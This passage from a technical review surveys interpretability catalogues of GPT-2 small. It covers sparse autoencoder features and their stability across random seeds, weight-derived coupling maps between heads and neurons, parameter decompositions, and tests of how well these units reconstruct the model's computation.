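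The sparsity penalty is lower when a combination of properties has its own feature. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes as six directions at right angles to one another. A dictionary with those six features can describe every coloured shape, but a blue square takes two of them, each at strength 1, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. A dictionary with nine features can give each coloured shape its own direction, halfway between its colour and its shape. A blue square then takes one feature at strength $\sqrt2$, and the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore pushes the dictionary towards the nine combinations, even if the model uses only the six simpler properties.

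Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in real dictionaries by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of one of the larger ones. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four to represent each feature. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into entries for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

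The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so many features probably contain something that their parts don't. The parts aren't necessarily more basic either, since they come from another SAE whose size somebody had to choose. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of basic features, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task.

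### Why the random seed changes the features

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features in an MLP of Pythia-160M, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was larger. Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret, so a single run misses features that people would consider meaningful. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

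On GPT-2 small, Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features had a match when the dictionaries were the same size. Part of the difference comes from how a match is defined, since Paulo and Belrose required the encoder directions to match as well as the decoder directions. The type of SAE matters too, and Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agree more than TopK ones on GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much more, calling a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

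| SAE type, layer 7 | Active per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

The ReLU dictionaries, the kind Bloom trained, are thus more reproducible but less accurate. Longer training doesn't remove the disagreement. In TopK SAEs, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

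Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the disagreement matters less than the raw counts suggest. Across 96 runs of the TopK dictionaries, unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Deleting unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones.

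The unstable features from different runs also lie in much the same part of the activation space, even when no two of them match. Gerasimov and colleagues used a toy model to show how this can happen. They made 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly on every run. They also found the plane each time but learned different directions within it, so a given direction reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

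Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary by pooling features from many runs, keeping those that recurred most and briefly training the result. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE. Pooling helps with the variation between random seeds but doesn't address the objection about size. If "blue square" is the description with the lowest penalty, every run may learn it, and the feature will then look perfectly stable.

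### How many features has anyone checked?

No one seems to have published a count of how many GPT-2 small features have been checked in any way. The studies that drew random samples give some idea.

| Dictionaries | Features | Checked by people | Checked by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's twelve layers | 294,912 | About half a dozen examples in the post | No random sample |
| Attention outputs | 344,064 | 360 | No random sample |
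| Braun and colleagues' SAEs | 15,000–41,000 live in each | Selected groups | About 200 in each |
| Leask and colleagues' 49,152-feature SAE | 49,152 | Selected examples | 1,000 |
| ICA | At most 9,984 | 50 | None |

The systematic human checks therefore cover about 0.1% of the attention-output features and 0.5% of the independent components. The model-based samples cover between 0.5% and 2% of each dictionary. Neuronpedia's users have examined other features in Bloom's set, but they chose which ones to look at, so their results can't show how good the rest are. Nearly all of the 294,912 features have at most a machine-written label that nobody is known to have tested.

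The model-based checks also differ in what they test. Leask and colleagues used 1,000 questions to test whether a feature's label fits the labels of its parts, but all of these labels could be wrong in the same way. Braun and colleagues had GPT-3.5 predict activations from each label, but only on passages where the feature was strongly active. By this measure, their end-to-end features with the later-layer term were at least as interpretable as ordinary ones.

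A high score for a feature's automatic label doesn't show that the feature is part of anything the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Few of the resulting features recurred across seeds, but the features' automatic labels could still score well.

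## Maps and decompositions made from the weights

An SAE's features depend on its size, random seed and training text. GPT-2 small's weights are fixed, so a catalogue made directly from them avoids some of this variation. In August 2026, Wang made one called a "communication map", which scores how well each part's output directions match the input directions of each later part.

### Scoring a connection

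If an early head writes to the residual stream in directions that a later head reads, the later head can pick up what the early one wrote. Let $W$ be the matrix through which one part writes and $R$ the matrix through which another reads. Wang defines their coupling coefficient as

$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two heads, this is the composition score that Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2021. Its square is a weighted average:

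$$C^2=\sum_{k,\ell}p_k\,q_\ell\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared weight on its $k$th direction, $q_\ell$ is the same share for the writer, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the two directions.

Suppose the stream has only four coordinates. The writer puts 80% of its squared weight on the first and 20% on the second, while the reader takes half of its input from the first and half from the third. They share only the first coordinate, so $C^2=0.8\times0.5=0.40$ and $C$ is about 0.63. If the writer's directions were random, $C^2$ would average 1/4. If the reader took equally from all four coordinates, $C^2$ would be 1/4 with every writer.

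In GPT-2 small, the chance level of $C^2$ is 1/768, whatever the weights of the two parts. For two neurons, $C$ is the absolute value of the cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads.

### The links in GPT-2 small

The map covers 633 million pairs, nearly all of them pairs of neurons. A head can influence a later head's queries, keys or values, and Wang scores each separately, giving 28,512 scores for the 9,504 pairs of heads. The table shows how many scores are more than two standard deviations from chance.

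| The early head writes into the later head's | Above chance | Below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 61% | 27% |
| Keys | 55% | 34% |
| Values | 25% | 65% |
| Any of these, in a model with random weights | 2% | 2% |

Many pairs of heads therefore use directions that overlap less than random directions would. In two Pythia models with public training snapshots, this low overlap developed after the strong couplings did. Wang does not settle why it is so common for values.

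Almost half of the scores are above chance, so Wang used a stricter test to find exceptional links. He compared each score with others of the same kind, between heads the same number of layers apart, and kept 1,051 links, using a threshold meant to limit false discoveries to 5%. About 6% of pairs in neighbouring layers have a link, compared with 13% of pairs ten or eleven layers apart. Because each pair was compared only with others at the same distance, these percentages don't show that distant heads are more strongly coupled on average.

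A standard clustering algorithm sorted the 133 linked heads into five communities of 19 to 38 heads, each spanning at least eight layers. The boundaries varied somewhat with the random seed, and one run in ten produced six communities. But in every run, the five strongest induction heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10) were in the same community as name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Previous-token head 4.11 had the strongest coupling to the keys of all five induction heads.

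Among the 623 million pairs of neurons, random directions would produce about 0.07 pairs with a cosine above 0.23. GPT-2 small has 78,861 such pairs, including 2,066 above 0.5, which Wang calls wires. On ordinary text, the activations of wired neurons have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This is limited evidence that wired neurons communicate, because neurons that respond to similar text would also be correlated.

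### Freezing the induction community

To test whether a community does anything as a group, Wang replaced the outputs of the thirty heads in the induction community with their averages. The test text was 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The unmodified model has a loss of 12.61 nats on the first 128 tokens and 0.21 on the copy. The difference, 12.40 nats, measures how much the model gains from copying.

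| Frozen heads | Number | Copying gain destroyed | Same number of random heads | Added loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| All except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

Freezing head 4.11 alone does little and freezing the other 24 heads does only moderate damage, but freezing all 25 destroys most of the copying. The 24 probably include heads that can replace 4.11 when it is frozen. In GPT-2 medium, the five strongest induction heads account for only 4.7% of the gain, while a community of 47 heads accounts for 93.4%.

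Random heads are a weak baseline, though. Balogh's screening found 16 induction heads and 11 previous-token heads in GPT-2 small, and freezing those heads, at most 27 in total, might do just as much damage. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the map identifies members that attention scores would miss. Wang also tested only this community, because its function was known in advance, so the other four still have no identified function.

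In one smaller test of the links from neurons to heads, Wang ranked neurons by their coupling to the five induction heads and froze the top 1,000. This removed 19.5% of the copying gain, while freezing random neurons from the same layers removed 0.1%. Freezing only the top 100 removed 0.6%, so their contribution is spread across many neurons.

### Two directions that copying depends on

Wang also used the coupling scores to look for important directions in the residual stream itself. The method adds up a direction's squared coupling with every head's query, key, value and output matrices and with the embedding, position and unembedding tables. It takes the ten directions with the highest totals, then picks the two that the position table uses most relative to the token table. Deleting a pair of directions $a$ and $b$, at right angles and of length one, means replacing the stream at the input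 of every layer, and again before the unembedding, with

$$x-(a\cdot x)\,a-(b\cdot x)\,b$$

| Deleted pair | Copying gain destroyed | Added loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen from the weights | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| Top two principal components of activations | 87.4% | 7.0 |
| Outlier coordinates 447 and 138 | 57.5% | 4.2 |
| Top two directions of the position table | 31.3% | 0.4 |
| Random | 0.2% | 0.1 |

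Deleting the pair chosen from the weights has a more specific effect than deleting the principal components. It raises the loss on the first run of random tokens only from 12.56 to 12.84, while the loss on the copy rises from 0.25 to 11.89. Deleting the principal components raises the loss on the first run to 18.40, so part of their effect is general damage.

Even so, a loss increase of 1.6 nats on ordinary text means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about five. Freezing the thirty-head community stops slightly more copying and raises the loss by only a third as much. The two directions must therefore carry much that the model uses for things other than copying.

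Choosing the directions also takes some judgement. Wang favoured positional directions because induction depends on knowing which token came before which. In Pythia-160M, choosing the two directions with the highest total coupling, regardless of position, destroyed 46% of the copying gain, compared with 95.8% for the positional directions.

### A different score gives different links

Yamagiwa and colleagues had ranked GPT-2 small's pairs of heads in January 2026, using another measure and leaving out the MLPs. Each head writes into a 64-dimensional part of the stream, and its queries, keys and values each read from one. Their score adds up the squared cosines of the 64 angles that describe how two such subspaces are tilted against each other:

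$$\mathrm{PK}=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The measure of overlap between two heads' subspaces is 64 if the subspaces are identical, zero if they are at right angles and about 5.3 on average if they are random. Unlike the coupling coefficient, it ignores how strongly a head uses each direction. Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that a few dominant directions can make the composition score high even when the heads otherwise have little in common. Wang, by contrast, weights directions because a direction in a head's keys that no query ever matches can't affect attention and so shouldn't count.

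Across all pairs, the two scores have rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either score, the correlations are −0.25 for queries, −0.11 for keys and 0.19 for values. Selecting pairs that are high on at least one score lowers the correlation automatically, but a map that shows only the strongest links still depends heavily on which score is used, and the weights alone don't settle that choice.

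The strongest links that Yamagiwa and colleagues found fit earlier results well. S-inhibition head 8.10 writes into the queries of name mover 9.6, and 4.11 writes into the keys of induction heads. Head 10.7 writes into the queries of 11.10, as expected if 11.10 suppresses a token less once 10.7 has suppressed it. Few of the strongest value links join two heads with known roles. Self-attending head 4.7 is a hub in the diagram, with links to the keys of many later heads.

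They support their score by noting that its top links involve more heads from the IOI circuit. But people have already studied those heads, and a strong link between two unstudied heads might be just as real.

Both scores are also limited, as Wang acknowledges, because they measure possible connections, which the model may never use. The link between 8.10 and 9.6 doesn't show on which texts 8.10 writes anything in the shared directions, or what it writes there.

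### Splitting a matrix into simple components

The map takes heads and neurons as its units, although many of them do several unrelated things. Parameter decomposition looks for better units by writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Component $c$ reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns.

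A matrix can be split into a sum of components in many ways. For example, the two-dimensional matrix that returns its input unchanged is the sum of one component for each axis, and also the sum of one component for each diagonal. If every input lies along one of the diagonals, each input needs only one diagonal component but both axis components. Preferring few active components therefore favours the diagonals, but only because the inputs lie along them.

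Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set out four requirements for a decomposition. The components should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary on any input, and each should be simple. Removing any combination of the unnecessary ones, wholly or partly, should also leave the output unchanged. The last requirement rules out a pair of components that cancel each other, since removing only one of them would change the output.

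They applied this to a four-layer model of their own. On average, 205 of its roughly 10,000 live components were necessary at each position. Random partial removals of the others raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84, so the fourth requirement roughly held. But when they searched for the most harmful removals, the KL divergence from the original predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25 after 160.

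### Two sentences about sport

Christensen and Smith published the first parameter decomposition of GPT-2 small in November 2025, in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They decomposed the model on only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and found 96 active components.

With only two sentences of text, most of the model's weights are irrelevant, so training can use them to build a shortcut, such as a component in the last layer that simply outputs "golf". To discourage this, Christensen and Smith replaced only a random subset of layers at each step and kept the original weights in the others, so that a shortcut couldn't depend on the rest of the decomposition being present.

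Two components in the first MLP were active only for "obe" and "Bryant", and one only for "Woods". Removing one athlete's directions from the original weights made the model much less likely to predict that athlete's sport and barely affected the sentence about the other athlete. A further check used 100 made-up prompts about other facts. The edited model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete.

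Christensen and Smith suggest that the model may store these facts in the first MLP. The edits may instead make the names harder for later layers to identify. Those layers identify tokens mostly by the first MLP's output, so weakening its response to "Woods" could impair everything the model knows about him. Testing the edited model on facts about Woods unrelated to golf would distinguish the two explanations.

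### All 72 matrices

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed each of the 72 weight matrices in GPT-2 small's layers into 6,144 components, for a total of 442,368. They used 2 billion tokens of OpenWebText.

Their method ties each component to a feature. An encoder like an SAE's reads the residual stream $r$ and switches on an average of 32 components per token in each matrix. Its output also has to rebuild $r$, so every component comes with a feature that is active on the same tokens. Leaving out scaling factors, training minimises

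$$\mathcal L=\Big\lVert Wx-\sum_c g_c\,(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c\Big\rVert^2+\lVert r-\hat r\rVert^2$$

where $g_c$ is 1 if component $c$ is on and 0 otherwise, and $\hat r$ is the rebuilt stream. The first term compares the components with the output of the matrix itself, so training doesn't have to run the rest of the model to learn from its predictions.

Cao and colleagues trace connections between components by multiplying what one component writes by how well its direction matches the one a later component reads. They count only tokens on which both are active. This adds information about actual use, which Wang's map lacks. In the layer 7 MLP, for example, a component active around NBC, ABC and Fox feeds one active in news contexts generally.

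The components are small but numerous. Excluding the encoders, they contain about 1.02 billion numbers, twelve times as many as the matrices they describe. The components active on a typical token contain about 5.3 million numbers, equivalent to 6% of the weights in the model's layers.

### What the components show about IOI

Cao and colleagues traced the IOI circuit through its heads on one prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The table lists the main components they found.

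| Head | Role in the circuit | Attention matches | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Previous-token | Tokens after a name with names | "Follows a name", and "follows John, James or Joan" |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token, disputed | " John" with " John" | A signal for repeated tokens |
| 5.5 | Induction | Names with tokens after a name | An induction signal |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | Prepositions with names, more strongly if repeated | Signals about male and female pronouns and about names |
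| 9.6 | Name mover | Prepositions and similar words with names | Raises female names, lowers male ones |

The connections between these components match the published circuit. The "follows a name" output of 4.11 feeds 5.5, and 3.0 and 5.5 both feed 8.6. Deleting one query component and one key component from 5.5 removed its induction pattern, and deleting such a pair from 8.6 greatly reduced its attention from " to" to the second " John". In a test on shuffled repeats of random tokens, the output component from 3.0 had the highest score for responding to repeats, which supports that head's disputed label.

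This is not fully independent, because Cao and colleagues used the published circuit to choose which heads and positions to examine. The connection scores also leave out LayerNorm. In head 4.11, four of the strongest contributions to its attention to " John" come from pairs of components that are active on 8.5% and 23% of all tokens and have no clear meaning.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some components are too broad. They found a component in head 5.5 for a token after any name, but none for the token after " John", and none in head 9.6 for " Mary". Several components for tokens after a name look alike, but only a few matter on this prompt, and the researchers couldn't determine why. They suggest that using more components per matrix might separate these cases.

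The missing " Mary" component is a serious gap. Raising female names and lowering male ones would explain how head 9.6 helps the model choose Mary over John, but not how the model chooses between John and Tom, or how the name movers copy the particular name they attend to. Gender may be part of what 9.6 writes, but testing a single prompt with one man and one woman makes gender look like the complete explanation.

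### Why the sum matters

Cao and colleagues don't train their components to meet two of the requirements that Bushnaq and colleagues set: that the components add up to the original matrix, and that unnecessary components can be removed in any combination. They had tried adding each requirement to a related method. To test the resulting components on one GPT-2 small matrix, they had a language model pick the odd one out of five text examples, four of which activated the same component. Its accuracy fell from 54% to 45% with the first requirement and to 18% with the second. Guessing would give 20%. But the first requirement improved another measure, which compared a component's meaning with that of the feature it affects most.

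More decompositions are possible if the components do not have to add up to the original matrix. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that inputs can lie along either axis or either diagonal. Four components, one for each direction, would reproduce every input with only one component active, so the first term of the loss would be zero. But the four components add up to twice the matrix, so subtracting them all from the weights would leave the negative of the matrix instead of zero.

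Cao and colleagues edit GPT-2 small by subtracting components from its original weights. They tested such edits on the first matrix of the layer 0 MLP, choosing components to change one feature of a separately trained sparse autoencoder (SAE). The target feature's share of the total change was 3.1 times what it was when they deleted random components, but still only 4%. The other 96% was spread over the rest of the SAE's features.

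## Testing the catalogues together

Weight components are the fourth kind of unit in GPT-2 small's catalogues, after heads, neurons and features. All four divide the same computation in different ways, so the catalogues' explanations can't simply be added up.

### One behaviour in four catalogues

All four have entries for copying from repeated text.

| Unit | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10 | Freezing them destroys 60.8% of the copying gain |
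| Neurons | The 1,000 with the strongest coupling to those heads | Freezing them destroys 19.5% |
| Features | Induction features in the layer 5 attention dictionary | One gets about two thirds of its weight from heads 5.0, 5.1 and 5.5 |
| Weight components | Pieces of head 5.5's matrices | Deleting one query component and one key component removes the head's induction pattern |

Wang also removed 92.3% of the copying gain by deleting two directions from the residual stream. Adding this to the first two rows of the table gives 173%. The total is above 100% because copying takes several steps, and breaking any one of them stops it. Many of the neurons also act through the five heads, so freezing the neurons removes some of the same gain as freezing the heads.

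Some units are the same object under two names. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their method, since each of its features reads one direction and writes another, as a weight component does. If many transcoder features are also "neurons in disguise", one neuron could appear in three catalogues. Nobody seems to have matched entries across the catalogues to see how often this happens.

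Greater-than has a similar history. Hanna and colleagues described it in terms of heads, whole MLPs and neurons, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* describes it again with transcoder features. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses it to test a third kind of dictionary, because the known circuit relies heavily on MLPs. All three accounts cover the same ability, so counting them separately would overstate how much of the model is understood.

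### Replacing several layers at once

A better test is to choose one kind of unit, put it in place throughout the model and see whether the model still works. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three ways to test substitutes for a model's MLPs:

- **Single-layer:** replace one MLP and leave the others alone.
- **Clean-input:** replace every MLP, but give each substitute the residual stream that the original model would have had at that point.
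- **Error-propagating:** replace every MLP and let each substitute read a stream that contains the earlier substitutes' mistakes.

Substitutes that reproduced each MLP's computation exactly would score about the same on all three tests. Only the error-propagating test shows whether the substitutes work together when they run the model, but nearly all the published scores for GPT-2 small's dictionaries come from single-layer tests.

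No one seems to have published GPT-2 small's loss with all twelve of Bloom's SAEs in place at once. When a reader asked about this, Bloom had tried only one at a time. *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* names this quantity the "compound cross-entropy loss increase", but lists GPT-2 small only as a model to try in future.

Bloom's single-layer results allow a rough guess at the loss with all twelve SAEs in use at once. The increases in loss from each SAE alone add up to 1.67 nats, which would raise the loss from 3.3 to about 5.0 and lower the geometric mean probability of the correct token by a factor of five. The real increase could be smaller, because each SAE reconstructs the whole residual stream, so a later SAE does no further damage by missing information that an earlier one already removed. It could also be larger, because the later SAEs would receive activations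 unlike any in their training.

In *Examining language model performance with reconstructed activations*, Anders and Bloom (2024) found signs of the second effect. They replaced the stream at one layer with its reconstruction, ran the rest of the model, and passed the altered stream through each later layer's SAE. The later SAEs usually reconstructed the stream less accurately and had more active features. Layer 9's SAE did badly whichever earlier layer they replaced, and layer 3's did especially badly when they replaced layer 2. They used only the first 100 tokens of each text, so the SAEs' failure beyond position 128 doesn't explain these results.

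A simple model shows how small errors can compound. Suppose each SAE adds an error of size $\varepsilon$, and the next layer multiplies any error already in the stream by $g$. After twelve SAEs, if the errors all point the same way, the total is

$$\varepsilon\,(1+g+g^2+\dots+g^{11})$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 5% of the stream's size, the total error is 36% for $g=0.9$, 60% for $g=1$ and 107% for $g=1.1$. Errors in unrelated directions would partly cancel, so the total would grow more slowly. Either way, the total depends heavily on $g$, which a single-layer test doesn't measure.

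*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) reports the nearest complete test, on a different model, a version of Pythia-410M adapted to predict cell types. Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders raised the loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing the MLPs raised it to 12.67. The transcoders thus recovered 79% of the loss, but the geometric mean probability of the correct token was still 8.6 times lower than in the original model.

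### Cross-layer transcoders and their scores

Cross-layer transcoders, the kind that Goodfire trained on GPT-2 small, are meant to work as a set. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell}$ holds the strengths of the features that read at layer $\ell$, the reconstructed output at layer $m$ is

$$\hat y^{\,m}=\sum_{\ell\le m}D^{\ell\to m}a^{\ell}$$

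where $D^{\ell\to m}$ contains the directions those features write at layer $m$. One feature can therefore stand for something that several MLPs build up together, which separate dictionaries might list again at each layer.

*CLT-Forge* (2026) presents software for training cross-layer transcoders. It reports that on GPT-2 and a Llama model, the transcoders explain 70–80% of the variance and reach a replacement score of about 0.8. This score is computed from an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. It is roughly the share of influence from input to output that passes through features rather than error terms. The GPT-2 graph for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is' scores 0.77.

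*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* counts the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, and uses "replacement" only for how closely the altered model's predictions match the original's. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure how well the model runs once its MLPs are replaced. An attribution graph uses the original model's attention patterns and adds back whatever the transcoders miss, so it reproduces the activations on its own prompt exactly, however good the transcoders are. Without those corrections, the results are much worse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites an 18-layer model whose most likely next token stayed the same on only about 50% of prompts.

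### What a loss increase costs in training

An increase of 0.2 or 0.3 in loss is easier to judge when converted into the training compute that would give a model the same loss. In OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), inserting an SAE with 16 million features at one layer of GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute. Rough extrapolations from scaling curves put most other SAEs at 1% to 10% of the original compute, or less.

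The conversion is harder for GPT-2 small because OpenAI released no smaller GPT-2 to compare it with. A single SAE at one of the worst layers causes an increase of 0.3. In the earlier comparison with Pythia, which is the closest guide, that was roughly the gap between one model and another nearly seven times its size.

Average loss is also a poor guide to particular answers. Anders and Bloom gave GPT-2 small 1,000 questions from Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and it got 26.6% right. SAE reconstructions lowered accuracy only a little in early layers and clearly in late ones. But the added loss had much the same distribution whether or not the SAE turned a right answer into a wrong one.

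### The part that SAEs fail to rebuild

If an SAE's errors were like random noise, later layers might mostly ignore them. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested this on Bloom's SAEs with 2 million tokens. For each activation $x$ and reconstruction $\hat x$, he picked a random point $x'$ at the same distance:

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert=\lVert\hat x-x\rVert$$

Putting $\hat x$ into the model changed its predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as putting in $x'$, as measured by KL divergence. For the attention-output SAEs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

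One possible reason was that an SAE's errors on neighbouring tokens reinforce one another, while random errors don't. To test this, Gurnee replaced only one token's activation. The reconstruction was still more than twice as harmful to that token's prediction as a random error. He also compared single reconstructions in layer 6 with 500 random points each. Many were about as harmful as a typical random point, and others were far worse. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers too, but he found no obvious pattern among these tokens.

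A reply to the post argued that the random points were too weak a baseline. GPT-2's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. An SAE's errors fall mostly in directions that the model uses, while random errors fall mostly in directions that matter little. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) supports this reply. When the random directions match the covariance of real activations, an ordinary SAE's errors have about the same effect as random ones. The errors of end-to-end SAEs still look unusual, because their effect is small up to a length of about 50 and then rises sharply.

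So ordinary SAEs probably don't make unusually harmful mistakes, but their mistakes still add the same amount of loss, whichever baseline is used for comparison.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gives another reason to think that reconstructions are mostly normal. It moves one activation step by step towards another and measures the model's output, which barely changes at first and then changes abruptly. Moving towards the SAE's reconstruction of the second activation gives almost the same curve, with the abrupt change slightly later. The reconstruction has lost some information, but the later layers otherwise treat it much like a real activation.

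In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a GPT-2 SAE with 64 active features leaves 0.7% of the variance unexplained when massive activations are included and 15% when they are excluded. Doubling the dictionary lowers the second figure to 13%, and doubling the number of active features lowers it to 11%.

It is less clear whether the missing part consists of features that a better dictionary would include. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues (2024) used a linear formula to predict the errors from the original activations of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The formula predicted about half of the error itself and over 90% of its size. Larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same text as smaller ones. The predictable half may contain features that the SAE hasn't learned, while some of the rest may be noise that the SAE introduces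 rather than a missing part of the model. Nobody seems to have made this split for GPT-2 small.

At least some of the error contains information that a model uses. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examines how Gemma 2 2B makes a verb agree with its subject in phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate". Replacing only the error terms with those from a prompt that calls for the other verb form pushes the model towards that form, which noise alone shouldn't do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also notes that removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupts circuits made of features, so the labelled part of such a circuit depends on the unlabelled error.

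### A check against features known from IOI

Most tests of SAEs have no answer key. The IOI circuit provides a partial one, because researchers already know what information its heads pass on. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, described each prompt by three attributes: the right name (IO), the repeated name (S) and which of the two comes first (Pos). They then computed a vector for every value of each attribute by averaging. For an activation $a$ in one of the circuit's heads, the vector for " Mary" as the right name is

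$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}}=\operatorname{mean}(a\mid\text{IO}=\text{Mary})-\operatorname{mean}(a)$$

and the reconstruction of $a$ adds up three such vectors:

$$\hat a=\operatorname{mean}(a)+u_{\text{IO}}+u_{\text{S}}+u_{\text{Pos}}$$

To make the model treat " Anna" as the right name, one subtracts the vector for " Mary" and adds the one for " Anna".

They compared these hand-made dictionaries with SAEs in three tests, each on a whole group of heads at once:

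1. **Sufficiency:** replace the activations with their reconstructions. The logit difference, normally about 3.3, should survive.
2. **Necessity:** keep only the average activation and the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The logit difference should fall as far as it does with the average alone.
3. **Control:** change one attribute by removing one feature and adding another. The model should then predict the same token as it does with the real activation from a prompt where that attribute is different.

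The hand-made dictionaries did well. Ordinary SAEs trained on IOI prompts passed the first two tests, but those trained on OpenWebText didn't. Both kinds were poor at control, and the OpenWebText ones were worse. TopK SAEs trained on IOI prompts did nearly as well as the hand-made dictionaries.

The OpenWebText result matters most for a general catalogue, because nobody can train a new SAE for every task a model might do. Many features in these SAEs had clear meanings. Some, for example, fired on nearly all the prompts with a certain name and on few others. But the SAEs still lost too much of the information the circuit needed, so good labels on individual features don't guarantee that the features together preserve enough information for the task.

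In the control test, Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the activation each edit removed, because an SAE with about 100,000 features could have a separate feature for every combination of names and order. Swapping one feature would then replace the whole activation, and the edit would succeed without separating the attributes.

They found that SAEs tend to learn features with large magnitudes at the expense of smaller ones, and often split one concept into many features. Both faults could make SAEs worse at this task. The test assumes that the three attributes are the right ones, which is reasonable given that the hand-made vectors worked. It also covers only templated prompts, and newer SAEs trained on web text might do better.

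### Finding a head from its description

A catalogue should also let people look up a function and find the part of the model responsible for it. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. The researchers automatically generated a description of each head, with separate fields for its name, associated functions, related heads, measurements, advice on interventions and attention scores. A search system then took a question in ordinary language and returned 30 heads.

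For IOI, the target was a list of seven heads in layers 7 to 9. Chouman and colleagues call all seven name movers, but the original circuit has only two name movers and two backups in those layers, so the list must include some S-inhibition heads.

| Search | Share of the seven heads found |
|---|---|
| Expected from 30 random heads | 21% |
| All six fields | 20% |
| Associated functions and related heads only | 41% |
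| The same text divided arbitrarily into two fields | 20–22% |

The best version found about three of the seven heads on average over eight phrasings of the question. Chouman and colleagues also report recovering five of the seven. How the text was organised mattered, since the same words divided arbitrarily did no better than chance. Adding more kinds of information made the search worse.

They then checked whether the retrieved heads mattered to the task. Together, the 30 heads restored 41% of the logit difference in a patching experiment, compared with 23% for random heads. The seven target heads restored only 12%, so part of the 41% comes from using more heads. No field picked out individual heads with significantly larger effects than others.

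The descriptions had also benefited from earlier research. A first version used grammatical properties and recovered 3 of 16 reference heads. Chouman and colleagues then switched to properties such as attention to the induction target and to the position of the right name, and recovered 13. The search can therefore help someone look up a function that researchers have already studied. They haven't shown that it can find the right head for a new function, which would be useful for the 93 heads with no established function.

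### What no catalogue explains on ordinary text

The catalogues leave most attention scores unexplained. Attribution graphs take their attention patterns from the original model, and so does the 76.9% result for head 10.7. The Python programs predict attention, but they misplace a good part of it and fit the simplest heads best. Neuronpedia offers graphs for another model, Qwen3-1.7B, in which sparse units replace attention and appear alongside transcoder features. GPT-2 small doesn't seem to have a comparable set of units.

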